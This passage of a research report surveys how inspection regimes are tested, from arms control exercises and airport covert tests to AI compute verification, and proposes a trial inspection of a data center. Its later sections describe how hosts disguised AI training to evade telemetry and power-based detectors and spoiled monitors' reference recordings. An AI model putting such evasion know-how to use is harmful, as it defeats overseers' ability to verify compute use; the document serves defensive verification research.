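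Radiologists from one practice, looking at the same images, found 88 percent of the cancers in an announced test and 70 percent during ordinary work. The two phases differed both in how common cancers were and in whether the radiologists were doing a laboratory study or their normal job. Evans and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of these differences. But the combined effect is what matters for judging inspection exercises, because an announced exercise differs from a real inspection in both ways.

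Very rare targets may be even harder to find. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

#### Does this apply to arms inspectors?

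People in these experiments examine one image at a time, whereas an inspection team has days to work and can discuss what it finds. A challenge inspection also starts from a specific suspicion, so the inspectors have a reason to expect to find something. The effect probably matters most in repetitive work, such as comparing photographs of seals, watching surveillance footage or checking a factory's monthly returns.

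Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Arms inspectors seldom get such feedback.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one worked, which was to interrupt the search with short bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. It also caused more false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that airport screeners who went through such a burst remained better at spotting threats after these became rare again. Regular drills might do the same for arms inspectors. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due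 to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead links the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If that is right, shorter shifts might help too.

Organizers could make an exercise more realistic by including mostly honest cases, but they would then need many more cases to test the same number of violations. To include 14 violations, they need 280 cases if 5 percent are violations. At 1 percent they need 1,400, which is possible if the cases are photographs of seals but not if they are visits to factories.

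### Covert tests of working inspectors

In a covert test, the inspectors do not know they are being tested. The best-known examples come from airport security. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that investigators posing as passengers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Government officials confirmed the results to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015).

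The screeners' detection rate was 3 out of 70, or 4 percent. Even allowing for chance, a true rate above about 12 percent is unlikely.

John Roth's office at the Department of Homeland Security ran the tests. In *TSA: Security Gaps*, his testimony to Congress that November, Roth (2015) explains that his auditors visited eight airports of different sizes, not the dozens the press had reported, and got consistent results at all of them. The auditors tested the whole checkpoint rather than one machine or task, and found failures in the equipment, the procedures and the staff's work. Some layers of security were "simply missing".

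The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had reason to expect this. Its own covert tests had produced similar results, Roth said in remarks quoted in Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. In 2006, screeners missed fake bombs in 75 percent of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60 percent of 75 tests at Chicago's O'Hare airport, according to Police Magazine (2007). The lower detection rate in 2015 does not prove that screening had worsened, because the testers may have carried different objects or hidden them better.

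These published figures give no false alarm rate, because every tester was carrying something forbidden. An airport could estimate that rate by counting how often screeners stop ordinary passengers and find nothing, since nearly all passengers are honest.

#### Could anyone test arms inspectors this way?

A covert tester attracts no attention at an airport because screeners see thousands of strangers. To test arms inspectors covertly, someone would have to persuade a host government to play the cheat. The head of an inspectorate could arrange for a member state to stage a small discrepancy during a routine visit, without telling anyone on the inspection team. But the inspectors might report a violation, and other governments might react, before anyone could explain that it was a test.

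Evans and colleagues had a similar problem, since a false cancer report could have caused real harm. They revealed that a case was planted only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. An inspectorate could likewise tell its team that evidence was planted after the team submitted its findings but before anyone sent them to member states. It would be simpler to start with office work, adding altered seal photographs or doctored returns to the material that analysts check every day.

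Even an announced exercise needs precautions to keep the inspectors from learning too much. In 1967, the control team and the inspectors attended some training sessions together. The referees could not ask about the fakes or the planned evasions in front of the inspectors, so the organizers held separate sessions for those subjects.

### Iraq after 1991

Real inspections can also serve as evidence if the truth comes out later. Moss (2001) notes in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* that states were long presumed to keep their treaty obligations, and that recent history had made this presumption look unreliable. Iraq, for example, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected its declared nuclear material without reporting a violation, while Iraq was running a large secret program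 to enrich uranium.

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The agency and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) gained much wider rights of access than ordinary treaties allow. In June 1991, acting on intelligence, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site at Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program the following month.

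The biological weapons program stayed hidden for much longer. Inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, and Iraq passed it off as a civilian factory. Over the next few years, UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported many tonnes of material for growing bacteria and could not account for a large part of it. UNSCOM was using a mass balance, a method inspectors had tried in the chemical plants of West Germany and France. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected the following month.

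A trial inspection modeled on the 1991 visit to Al Hakam would have counted as a miss, although the inspection campaign as a whole eventually succeeded. An exercise lasting a few days can therefore understate what a real inspectorate would find, because a real one can return repeatedly, trace imports and get help from spies and defectors. An exercise can also overstate it, because no red team has had a government's resources or years to practice.

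#### When the weapons were gone

Iraq was later the subject of a false alarm. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and apparently its biological weapons at about the same time. Iraq could not produce adequate records of the destruction and had continued to obstruct inspectors.

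UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made more than 700 visits in less than four months. They found no stockpiles but could not resolve all the old questions. The American and British governments cited those gaps in arguing that Iraq still had weapons. The inspectors had not claimed to find any, so the error lay mainly in how governments interpreted an incomplete report. Scoring only the inspectors would miss this kind of failure, and few exercises include the officials who read the report.

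Iraq also differed from the hosts in most exercises, who are either honest or hiding one specific thing. It had cheated, then destroyed much of the evidence, and still had other secrets to protect. A control team could script such a host by giving it no remaining forbidden weapons and no reliable proof that it had destroyed the ones it once had.

One country is not enough to estimate a detection rate from. Iraq was also unusual because it lost a war and was then occupied, which is why so much is known about its programs. Known violations are a biased sample because they exclude any that were never discovered.

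### Who wants the exercise to succeed?

The people who run an exercise often care about the result. Lord Chalfont wanted the search of southern England to convince skeptics that cheating was hard, and Britain's chemical weapons trials tested whether an honest host could show it was complying. Such organizers may choose a convenient site or an easy scenario without meaning to mislead anyone.

Selective publication can create a false impression even when every exercise is honest. Suppose ten governments each stage three violations, and inspectors catch half of all violations on average. Each government's inspectors have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten exercises is 74 percent. If only that government publishes its results, readers will learn only that inspectors caught three violations out of three.

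#### Limits on the red team

People who play cheaters in an exercise have to keep it safe and finish on time, while real cheaters do not. In 1967 the organizers had to avoid interfering with normal production at the weapons plants, and they used fairly simple evasions. Organizers of test-ban exercises can only plant traces of an explosion. The auditors who got past the airport checkpoints in 2015 had no special training for it, so they were not especially skilled attackers, as Zenko observes in *How Not to Red Team*.

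An exercise with a weak red team provides stronger evidence when the inspectors fail than when they succeed. If untrained auditors can carry weapons through a checkpoint, a well-prepared attacker probably can too. But inspectors who catch an inexperienced red team with a small budget may still miss a government that has spent years planning its deception.

Limits on an exercise can also make inspectors look worse than they are. In 1967, safety rules kept the inspectors from handling plutonium themselves, and unrelated tools left in the sealed work cabinets may have confused them. At Oak Ridge, the plant's schedule forced some teams to do laboratory steps out of order.

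#### Keeping the results secret

Organizers have good reason to hide some results, because a list of successful tricks would help the next cheater. Roth accepted that TSA was justified in classifying the detailed results of the 2015 tests. But secrecy also protects agencies from embarrassment. *Transparency at TSA* (Roth 2017) describes how the agency tried to remove a sentence saying that some passengers did not have to take off their shoes, although its own website contained the same information. Roth's office also waited almost six months for TSA to decide what could be published about computer security at Kennedy airport in New York.

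Roth credits public reports and hearings with finally making the agency change. His earlier experience supports this. A covert test of baggage screening in 2014 found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of new investment.

Organizers of an inspection exercise could keep the methods secret and still publish the numbers of violations staged, violations caught, honest cases, and false accusations. Low detection figures might encourage cheating, but without these totals, a legislature asked to approve a treaty would have to rely on the organizers' opinion of their own exercise.

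### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

| Design | What it measures | Can it give error rates? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop game | Gaps in the rules, how players interpret evidence | Only for judgment on paper | The control team supplies the evidence |
| Trial at a compliant site | Time, staffing, disputes, protection of secrets | False alarms only, with many trials | Nobody is cheating |
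| Blind test with fakes | Recognizing a violation at a known place | Yes, both | Inspectors expect cheating |
| Area search with hidden forces | Finding sites as well as recognizing violations | Yes, if referees record the true totals | The host may be too easy to find |
| Full-scale field exercise | The whole inspection under time pressure | In theory, but each exercise adds one result | Planted evidence and help from referees |
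| Covert test | Everyday performance | Detection, with false alarms from routine records | Hard to arrange when the host is a state |
| Real case exposed later | Performance against a real government | No | Few cases, and not a fair sample |

Several kinds of evidence indicate that mistakes or information from outside the inspection often expose cheats. A broken instrument and a careless remark did so in 1967, as did import records and a defector in Iraq. In such cases, training better inspectors would help less than making sure they hear about the mistake and can follow it up. The evidence also indicates that procedures break down on their own, as they did with the laptop at Jülich and the missing layers of security at American airports.

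The results differ most on how well inspectors detect violations. Hosts of the chemical weapons trials concluded that inspectors could confirm or dispel a suspicion with reasonable certainty, while the laboratory tests of 1967 and the airport tests of 2015 both produced detection rates of about 4 percent. The tasks were very different, so the 4 percent figures don't predict how well chemical weapons inspectors would do. But the tests with hidden violations did measure detection, which most of the chemical weapons trials did not.

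The evidence is also mixed on whether obstruction is a sign of cheating. In the Kazakhstan and Jordan exercises, and in Iraq in 1991, the host obstructed inspectors where it had something to hide. But by 2002, Iraq's long record of obstruction suggested it had weapons that no longer existed. Organizers could study this by telling some honest hosts to obstruct the inspectors and some cheating hosts to cooperate, then comparing how often the inspectors accused each group of cheating.

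## Tests of AI verification so far

By late 2026, researchers had tested several instruments for checking what AI chips are doing, and some researchers had tried to fool the instruments. Most of the tests covered a single chip or server, and the same people usually designed both the detector and the evasions. Apparently nobody has yet held a trial inspection of a working data center with hosts, inspectors and a staged violation. The closest project is a testbed that the startup Lucid Computing is setting up in Europe, with an outside institute planning the attacks.

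### What a state might have to prove

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both run on the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large data center has many thousands of them.

Ideally, an agreement would ban dangerous AI directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that people understand the dangers too poorly for that, and proposes checking for large training runs instead. Depending on the agreement, a state might have to prove:

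- how many advanced chips it has and where they are;
- that certain chips ran only inference during a given period;
- how much computation the chips did;
- that the model in use is one that has passed agreed tests;
- that a permitted training run used the agreed code and data.

Several of these claims appear in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

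Researchers have proposed six main kinds of technical check:

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in telemetry | Software reads the chip's own figures for power, temperature and memory use | The host may control the software |
| Confidential computing | The chip signs a statement of which code and model it has loaded | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record fingerprints of all data going in and out | A missed cable leaves a gap |
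| Analog sensors | Meters outside the chip measure power or other physical signals | The signals are noisy and coarse |
| Recomputation | Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results | Honest results also vary |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The host proves mathematically that it ran a computation, without revealing the data | Proofs have been far slower than the computation itself |

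More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed most of these at a workshop in May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organizers' account, says many of the approaches are not ready to deploy at scale.

### Recognizing disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the broadest test. They recorded telemetry from 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to servers with eight data center GPUs. They used these records to build a classifier, a program that separates training from other activity. Over five rounds, they both devised new disguises for training and rebuilt the classifier to detect them. By the end they had tried 20 families of evasion.

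The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but it had been built using examples of many of the disguises. To estimate its accuracy on new ones, the researchers rebuilt it without each family of disguises in turn and tested it on the omitted family. Its average accuracy fell to 92.2 percent. It detected each disguise that spread training over several GPUs at least 99.6 percent of the time, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips.

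In the last round, the attackers could study the classifier, and at first they evaded it up to 94 percent of the time. After the defenders rebuilt it using some of these attacks, it caught 43 to 87 percent of the others. Rahman and Tajdari call this round a disaster scenario, like a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. However, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a forum post, argues that states that distrust each other would both insist on examining the detector, so inspectors should expect an attacker who knows it. The British and American warhead exercise supports this, since the hosts expected an equal say in testing the inspectors' equipment. The 43 to 87 percent is therefore more relevant to a treaty than the 98.2 percent, at least for single chips.

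The defenders also had the advantage of knowing, after each round, exactly which runs contained disguised training, so they could train the classifier to recognize them. A real inspectorate would learn about a successful evasion only if someone revealed it or its own red team had thought of it first.

#### Measuring from outside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the host could not forge the telemetry, but preventing forgery would require protected hardware. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 other tasks, and their classifier sorted the recordings with 97 percent accuracy.

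They then recorded 680 examples of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had seen the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. Its detection rate for the fourth was lower and uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised the rate to at least 98 percent, but the researchers wrote the rule after seeing the problem. A host that knew the rule could look for a way around it, and the researchers did not run another round of attacks.

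Inspectors may not get close enough to put a probe on every GPU, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, an honest data center would have about three false alarms a day, so for a full day of monitoring the paper used a much stricter limit of 0.1 percent per run.

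Only one of eight hiding strategies worked against the method, concealing training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used this strategy. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is, because the researchers had no power measurements from a real data center with many GPUs. The method would also flag other work whose power use has a similar rhythm.

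Hiding made training less efficient in both studies. The four disguises on the H200 slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The best strategy against the facility meter did not slow the chips, but in small-scale tests the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computation for an equally good model. This inefficiency might deter a company, but a government that considered the model vital to its security might accept it.

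### False alarms and faulty reference recordings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that was not training. If one of 1,000 chips were secretly used for training and the classifier checked each chip once, it would probably flag that chip, but also about 31 of the others. Most of the runs in the test involved training, so a much larger share of the alarms were correct than would be under an agreement that most hosts obeyed.

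*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors first record a chip's supply current while it does the host's declared work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from the recording. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

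If the 188 episodes were independent, this result would put the detection rate above 98 percent. But they all used the same type of evasion on the same chip on one day, and 47 began while an alarm was already on. In separate recordings, the detector also flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods containing training disguised in other ways. Unlike the evasions in Rahman and Tajdari's final round, none of these adapted to the detector.

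The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time, when it ran inference. No alarms occurred during inference, though so short a test is compatible with a true rate of up to six false alarms an hour. The one alarm came while the chip was idle, and at that rate 1,000 idle chips would produce about 120 false alarms an hour.

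The reference recording is the method's weakest point. If it left out some of the declared work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so inspectors would at least know something was wrong. But with one faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during declared work, just as a good monitor would. A host could cause the same kind of failure by tampering with the recording.

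Inspectors can check a monitor by openly running some training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the one that had missed every episode flagged 0.17 percent. Kimpson found that this check does not expose every corrupted reference, because ordinary training is easier to recognize than well-hidden training. He compares the recording to the template in warhead verification, such as the one for TRIS at Jülich, which inspectors also have to prove is genuine.

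### Measuring computation and checking the model

Measuring how much computation a chip did is harder than recognizing what kind of work it was doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this with Nvidia A100 GPUs, assuming a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because they measured capacity in the number format that the host declared, and chips handle some formats faster.) The 116 percent was a theoretical limit, but a schedule designed to evade detection hid at least 41 percent. The limit fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could rerun the declared work and the agreement imposed other restrictions.

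Rerunning work can also show whether a company is using the model it claims to use. Inspectors send the same input to a trusted copy and compare the answers. The same model can still give different answers because of small differences in how chips do the arithmetic. In an experiment described in *DiFR* (2025), the same input produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 attempts. *DiFR* presents a method that allows for this variation and includes a small case study of outside companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, a model with downloadable weights.

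Comparing answers can expose a substituted model, but it can't detect work that the host leaves out of its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every data cable. The taps would commit the host to a fixed record, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any part of it. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200s, but its article gives no test results.

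### The Lucid testbed

The projects described so far test one method at a time, and the builders mostly attack their own work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test several methods together on computers in everyday use. The computers belong to a government-funded research institute, which Lucid does not name. In the first version, Lucid is adding verification equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. The equipment has to support three claims:

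- **Where the computing happens.** A separate security device starts before the rest of the server, checks its components and establishes its identity. Auditors can then check the location of that particular server.
- **How the operator uses the chips.** The operator signs a list of jobs, and a computer inside the cluster compares the list with power and network measurements.
- **Which model is loaded.** The processors produce signed evidence of the software and model they are running.

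The system then issues a receipt with the results. It does not keep a full copy of the network traffic, and it is designed to protect model weights, customer data and other secrets.

The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid does not review the test plan in advance. The attacks will include forged evidence, false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering. The institute also hosts the servers, which makes the test more realistic because a cheating state would control the building too. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on how to publish the results, including failures, to guard against selective publication.

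Lucid has set four targets for the project, which is due to last 18 months:

- estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10 percent against H100 benchmarks;
- detect an unauthorized change in the GPUs' location;
- detect network traffic above the approved limits;
- fix every high or critical security vulnerability that the tests uncover.

These targets would be more informative if they set a number of attempts and a limit on false alarms, though the institute's own plan may include both. Detecting one unauthorized move would meet the second target but reveal little about the detection rate.

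The 10 percent target amounts to the work of fewer than two GPUs in the testbed, but 10,000 GPUs in a data center with 100,000. The benchmark shows how accurate the estimate is when nobody is trying to distort it. In the A100 tests by Kimpson and colleagues, deliberate deception hid far more than 10 percent of capacity from a meter used alone. The red team's attempts to falsify the power readings will therefore be more informative than the benchmark.

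Lucid acknowledges that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the hardest parts are the number of devices on the network cables and making sure workers installed them properly. The system cannot check undeclared computers, and some information may still leak through side channels, though Lucid plans to limit and measure this leakage. Amodo, writing after the July 2026 request, describes the testbed as already operating. Neither company's article includes results from it.

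### From instruments to a whole inspection

Amodo's Verification SitRep also assesses the field's progress. According to Lucid Computing's summary, the algorithms for recomputation (rerunning declared work) have made significant progress, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not. The SitRep rates four areas "not on track": the security of the recomputation servers, verification reporting, assurance that network taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Both firms build verification systems and benefit if funders see these gaps as urgent, but the published tests are consistent with the assessment.

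The gaps resemble practical problems in the warhead exercises, such as the misplaced laptop at Jülich. Inspectors at a data center would have to make sure that nobody moved a tap, replaced a server or connected another cable while they were away. Testing a current probe on a laboratory bench cannot show how well they would do this.

| Part of an AI inspection | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
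| Finding undeclared data centers | Apparently no field exercise |
| Confirming where declared chips are | Part of Lucid's plan for two servers |
| Recognizing training on a known chip or server | Several tests with simulated cheating |
| Recognizing training across a large data center | Simulation of a facility's power meter |
| Checking which model is running | Small case study of commercial providers, and part of Lucid's plan |
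| Installing and guarding inspection equipment | "Not on track" for network taps, according to Amodo |
| Negotiating access and resolving disputes | Apparently no exercise |

A host could also divide a training run among several data centers. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, proposed a way for cloud companies to detect this. Rahman and Tajdari point out that it would work only if each company could reliably recognize what was running on its own GPUs. Their tests covered several GPUs in one server but not several sites.

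So far, most work on complete systems has been on paper. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centers. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a two-day meeting in Berkeley where about 40 people planned small demonstrations of network taps and secure verification computers. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 people worked with arms control data at a two-day research event in April 2026. Neither event included a practice inspection. Apparently, no government has published results from a tabletop exercise or a trial visit to a data center for an AI agreement.

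Such an exercise would also have to cover what happens after an alarm. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. The alarms were correct, because the work was undeclared, but inspectors could not tell from an alarm alone whether the host had broken a ban on training or forgotten to list a harmless job. To find out, they would have to question the staff, examine records and perhaps ask for access that the host did not want to give.

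## How to stage a trial inspection for an AI agreement

A trial inspection for an AI agreement would have to test the instruments, the inspectors and the rules together. Organizers could run a long blind test at a small data center, a short role-played visit to the same site, and a separate search for a site the host has not declared. Apparently nobody has published a plan that covers all three, but most of the parts can be drawn from proposals for AI verification and from what worked or failed in arms control exercises.

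| Part of the trial | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| Claim that a cluster ran only inference | Published by Lucid Computing and Amodo |
| Red team independent of the builders, publication rules agreed first | Published by Lucid Computing |
| Sensors that the inspectors own | Published by Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Reference recordings made in front of inspectors | Published by Kimpson |
| Agreed steps for following up an alarm | Published in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* |
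| Random mix of honest and cheating weeks | Inferred from Field Test 34 |
| Varied access and a count of exposed secrets | Inferred from Field Test 34 |
| Sealed record kept by a control team | Inferred from Field Test 34 and the test-ban exercises |
| Visit with managed access | Inferred from the chemical weapons trials |
| Search for an undeclared site | Inferred from Exercise First Look |

### The claim and the cluster

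In the main test, the host claims each week that its cluster only ran inference for users and did not train any models. The claim matters because a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would permit supervised inference but prohibit some training. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about a group of chips, the treaty would require the host to switch them off.

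The claim is hard to prove because it is negative. The host has to account for every hour because a single hour of training would refute it. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

Suppose the cluster has 128 GPUs in 16 servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving a group of that size fast internal connections but very slow external ones, which could carry text answers but not the updates that computers exchange during training. Without this limit, several small clusters could share one training run, and inspectors at a single site would see only part of it.

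The control team has to set a minimum amount of training that counts as a violation. Otherwise, the red team could win by training for a minute, which would not matter to any government. *A System Overview* leaves open how much covert evasion would be consequential. A trial could set the minimum at 5 percent of capacity. In a week, 128 GPUs provide 21,504 GPU-hours, so the red team would have to hide at least 1,075 of them, equivalent to six or seven GPUs running all week.

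The control team should also test the red team's model before and after each cheating week to confirm that it improved. An alarm can't confirm this, because Kimpson found that his monitor flagged both real training and a run that discarded everything it had learned.

### Recording honest work first

Before the first scored week, the inspectors attach their own current probes and record the cluster doing its declared work. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness this recording, because a host can easily spoil it. In his experiment, adding a minute and a half of training to a 28-minute recording completely hid one kind of disguised training. Ordinary training still set off the alarm, so testing the monitor with that alone would not have revealed the problem. The inspectors should therefore test it with disguised training too. The red team should also be free to attack the recording.

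The recording also has to span several days and cover every kind of job the host will declare. In a rough check, Kimpson found that a monitor using a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. When the recording left out the stage in which a model reads its users' prompts, the monitor flagged all of that work.

### Running the honest and cheating weeks

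Each week is one case, and the trial would proceed as follows:

1. The control team draws a random order of honest and cheating weeks. It gives both sides a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list later.
2. Before each week, the control team tells the red team, and nobody else, whether to cheat.
3. The host submits a list of jobs, and the cluster serves openly available models. In a cheating week, the red team also trains a model and disguises the work.
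4. The inspectors watch the sensors, request records and ask questions. At the end of the week, they report training, no training, or that they could not tell.
5. The control team records the verdict beside the truth and reveals neither until the trial ends. Technicians wipe the machines before the next week.

Most of the host's staff should not know which kind of week it is, because in 1967 a technician's careless remark gave away one of the evasions. The inspectors should not know how many weeks of each kind to expect, or they could adjust their verdicts to match those numbers.

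Honest weeks need to include some harmless irregularities, or the inspectors would learn to treat every oddity as cheating. The control team could have staff replace a failed server, install an update or leave a harmless job unlisted. It could also run work that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a scientific program with a regular cycle, or user requests that arrive at fixed intervals, could falsely trigger their power-meter method.

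The control team should score a verdict of "could not tell" according to its consequences under the treaty. Under the draft treaty, that verdict could force the host to switch off its chips. This would do the same harm as a false accusation in a week when the host was honest, and would stop the violation in a week when it was cheating. The control team should therefore count the verdict as an accusation in both kinds of week. If a treaty attached no consequences to the verdict, the team should count it as a clearance.

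#### Keeping the builders and the red team apart

The people who build the detector should not know how the red team plans to fool it, a rule Lucid's testbed already follows. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught one disguise only 48 to 88 percent of the time when it had not been trained on it, and 86 to 100 percent of the time after it had been trained on the same disguise used with other AI models. If the red team's plans leaked to the builders, the trial would measure this easier task.

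The red team should have the detector's full design and a copy of the equipment to practice on. *A System Overview* points out that a state could test its attacks in secret on replicas and use only those that worked reliably.

### What 118 weeks would cost

To support a detection rate above 95 percent and a false alarm rate below 5 percent, the inspectors would have to judge 59 cheating weeks and 59 honest ones without a mistake. At one cluster this would take two years and three months, and one missed violation would add 34 cheating weeks.

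| Cheating + honest weeks | Time at one cluster | Computing cost | Result if every verdict is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 10 weeks | $0.4 million | Detection above 55%, false alarms below 45% |
| 14 + 14 | 28 weeks | $1.2 million | Detection above 81%, false alarms below 19% |
| 59 + 59 | 118 weeks | $5.1 million | Detection above 95%, false alarms below 5% |

These costs assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour and leave out salaries, which could well be larger. Even the longest trial would leave honest hosts exposed to false accusations, because a false alarm rate of 5 percent a week means two or three a year at each site.

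A trial's sample size is the number of separate attempts to cheat, not the number of shorter periods within them. One week contains 2,016 five-minute readings from a power meter, but readings from the same training run resemble one another. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs with their most effective disguise, the evidence in 25 of them did not build up over time, so their test would not have flagged those runs however long they were monitored.

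Organizers could cut the time to about seven months by using four clusters, although a flaw in the clusters' shared equipment could cause the same mistake at all four. Organizers could also shorten each case to a day, but inspectors would then have little time to follow up an alarm, and that follow-up is a large part of what the trial should test.

#### What a smaller trial could establish

The 28-week trial is a sensible first step. Its estimates of error rates would be too uncertain to support a treaty on their own, but it would show how many people the work takes and how long an alarm takes to resolve. It would also show what usually causes false alarms, which *A System Overview* says testing has to establish before anyone deploys such a system. The red team should use the same evasion in all 14 cheating weeks, choosing the one it thinks most likely to succeed.

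A short trial is also much better at exposing a weak system than at certifying a strong one. If the true detection rate were 95 percent, inspectors would miss three or more of five cheating weeks in only about one in 900 trials. Such a result would justify sending the equipment back to its builders after only a few months.

### Varying access and counting secrets

In Field Test 34, nobody could separate the effect of access from that of practice. An AI trial can avoid this problem because the control team can copy sensor recordings. Several inspection teams could judge the same week from different evidence:

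- One team gets the host's list of jobs and readings from a power meter for the whole site.
- Another also gets the current probes on individual GPUs and fingerprints of the network traffic.
- A third can also rerun samples of the declared work.

If the third team catches cheating that the first misses, the extra access probably made the difference. Rotating the teams among the access levels would keep one unusually good team from distorting the comparison. All the teams judge the same weeks, so the comparison doesn't require extra weeks.

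Observers would count the secrets that each access level exposes, such as the design of a model, the number of customers or how busy the cluster is. Even a probe that measures electric current may expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the designs and weights of AI models, and even to reconstruct users' text. The observers could give the probe's recordings to specialists and ask them to extract as much as possible. The control team could plant invented secrets beforehand, such as an unusual model design, and check whether the specialists find them.

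Less detailed recordings might protect secrets and still be almost as useful to inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256, and their classifier performed almost as well. A trial could test whether taking fewer measurements also makes secrets harder to extract, and whether it helps a host disguise training.

### A visit to the data center

After an alarm, the inspectors could visit the site for two or three days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes site inspections as possible now but labor-intensive. It also cites a judgment that the highest level of AI auditing, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of chips, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Organizers could start with an announced visit and give less notice for later ones.

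The inspectors would count the GPUs, trace cables, check seals and compare the job list with the machines' records. The hosts would escort them, turn off screens and cover unrelated equipment. The hosts could also use random selective access, as in the British chemical weapons trials, and let the inspectors choose 4 of the 16 servers to open. The inspectors would then have a 25 percent chance of finding a single altered server, or a 73 percent chance of finding at least one if four were altered.

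Interviews need testing too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include them among six main verification methods, but note that their value depends on whether accomplices can lie without being caught. In the trial, a few staff would know about the hidden training and have instructions to deny it. The interviewers would judge whether each person was lying, and the control team would score those judgments as it scores the weekly verdicts.

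#### Copies leave no trace

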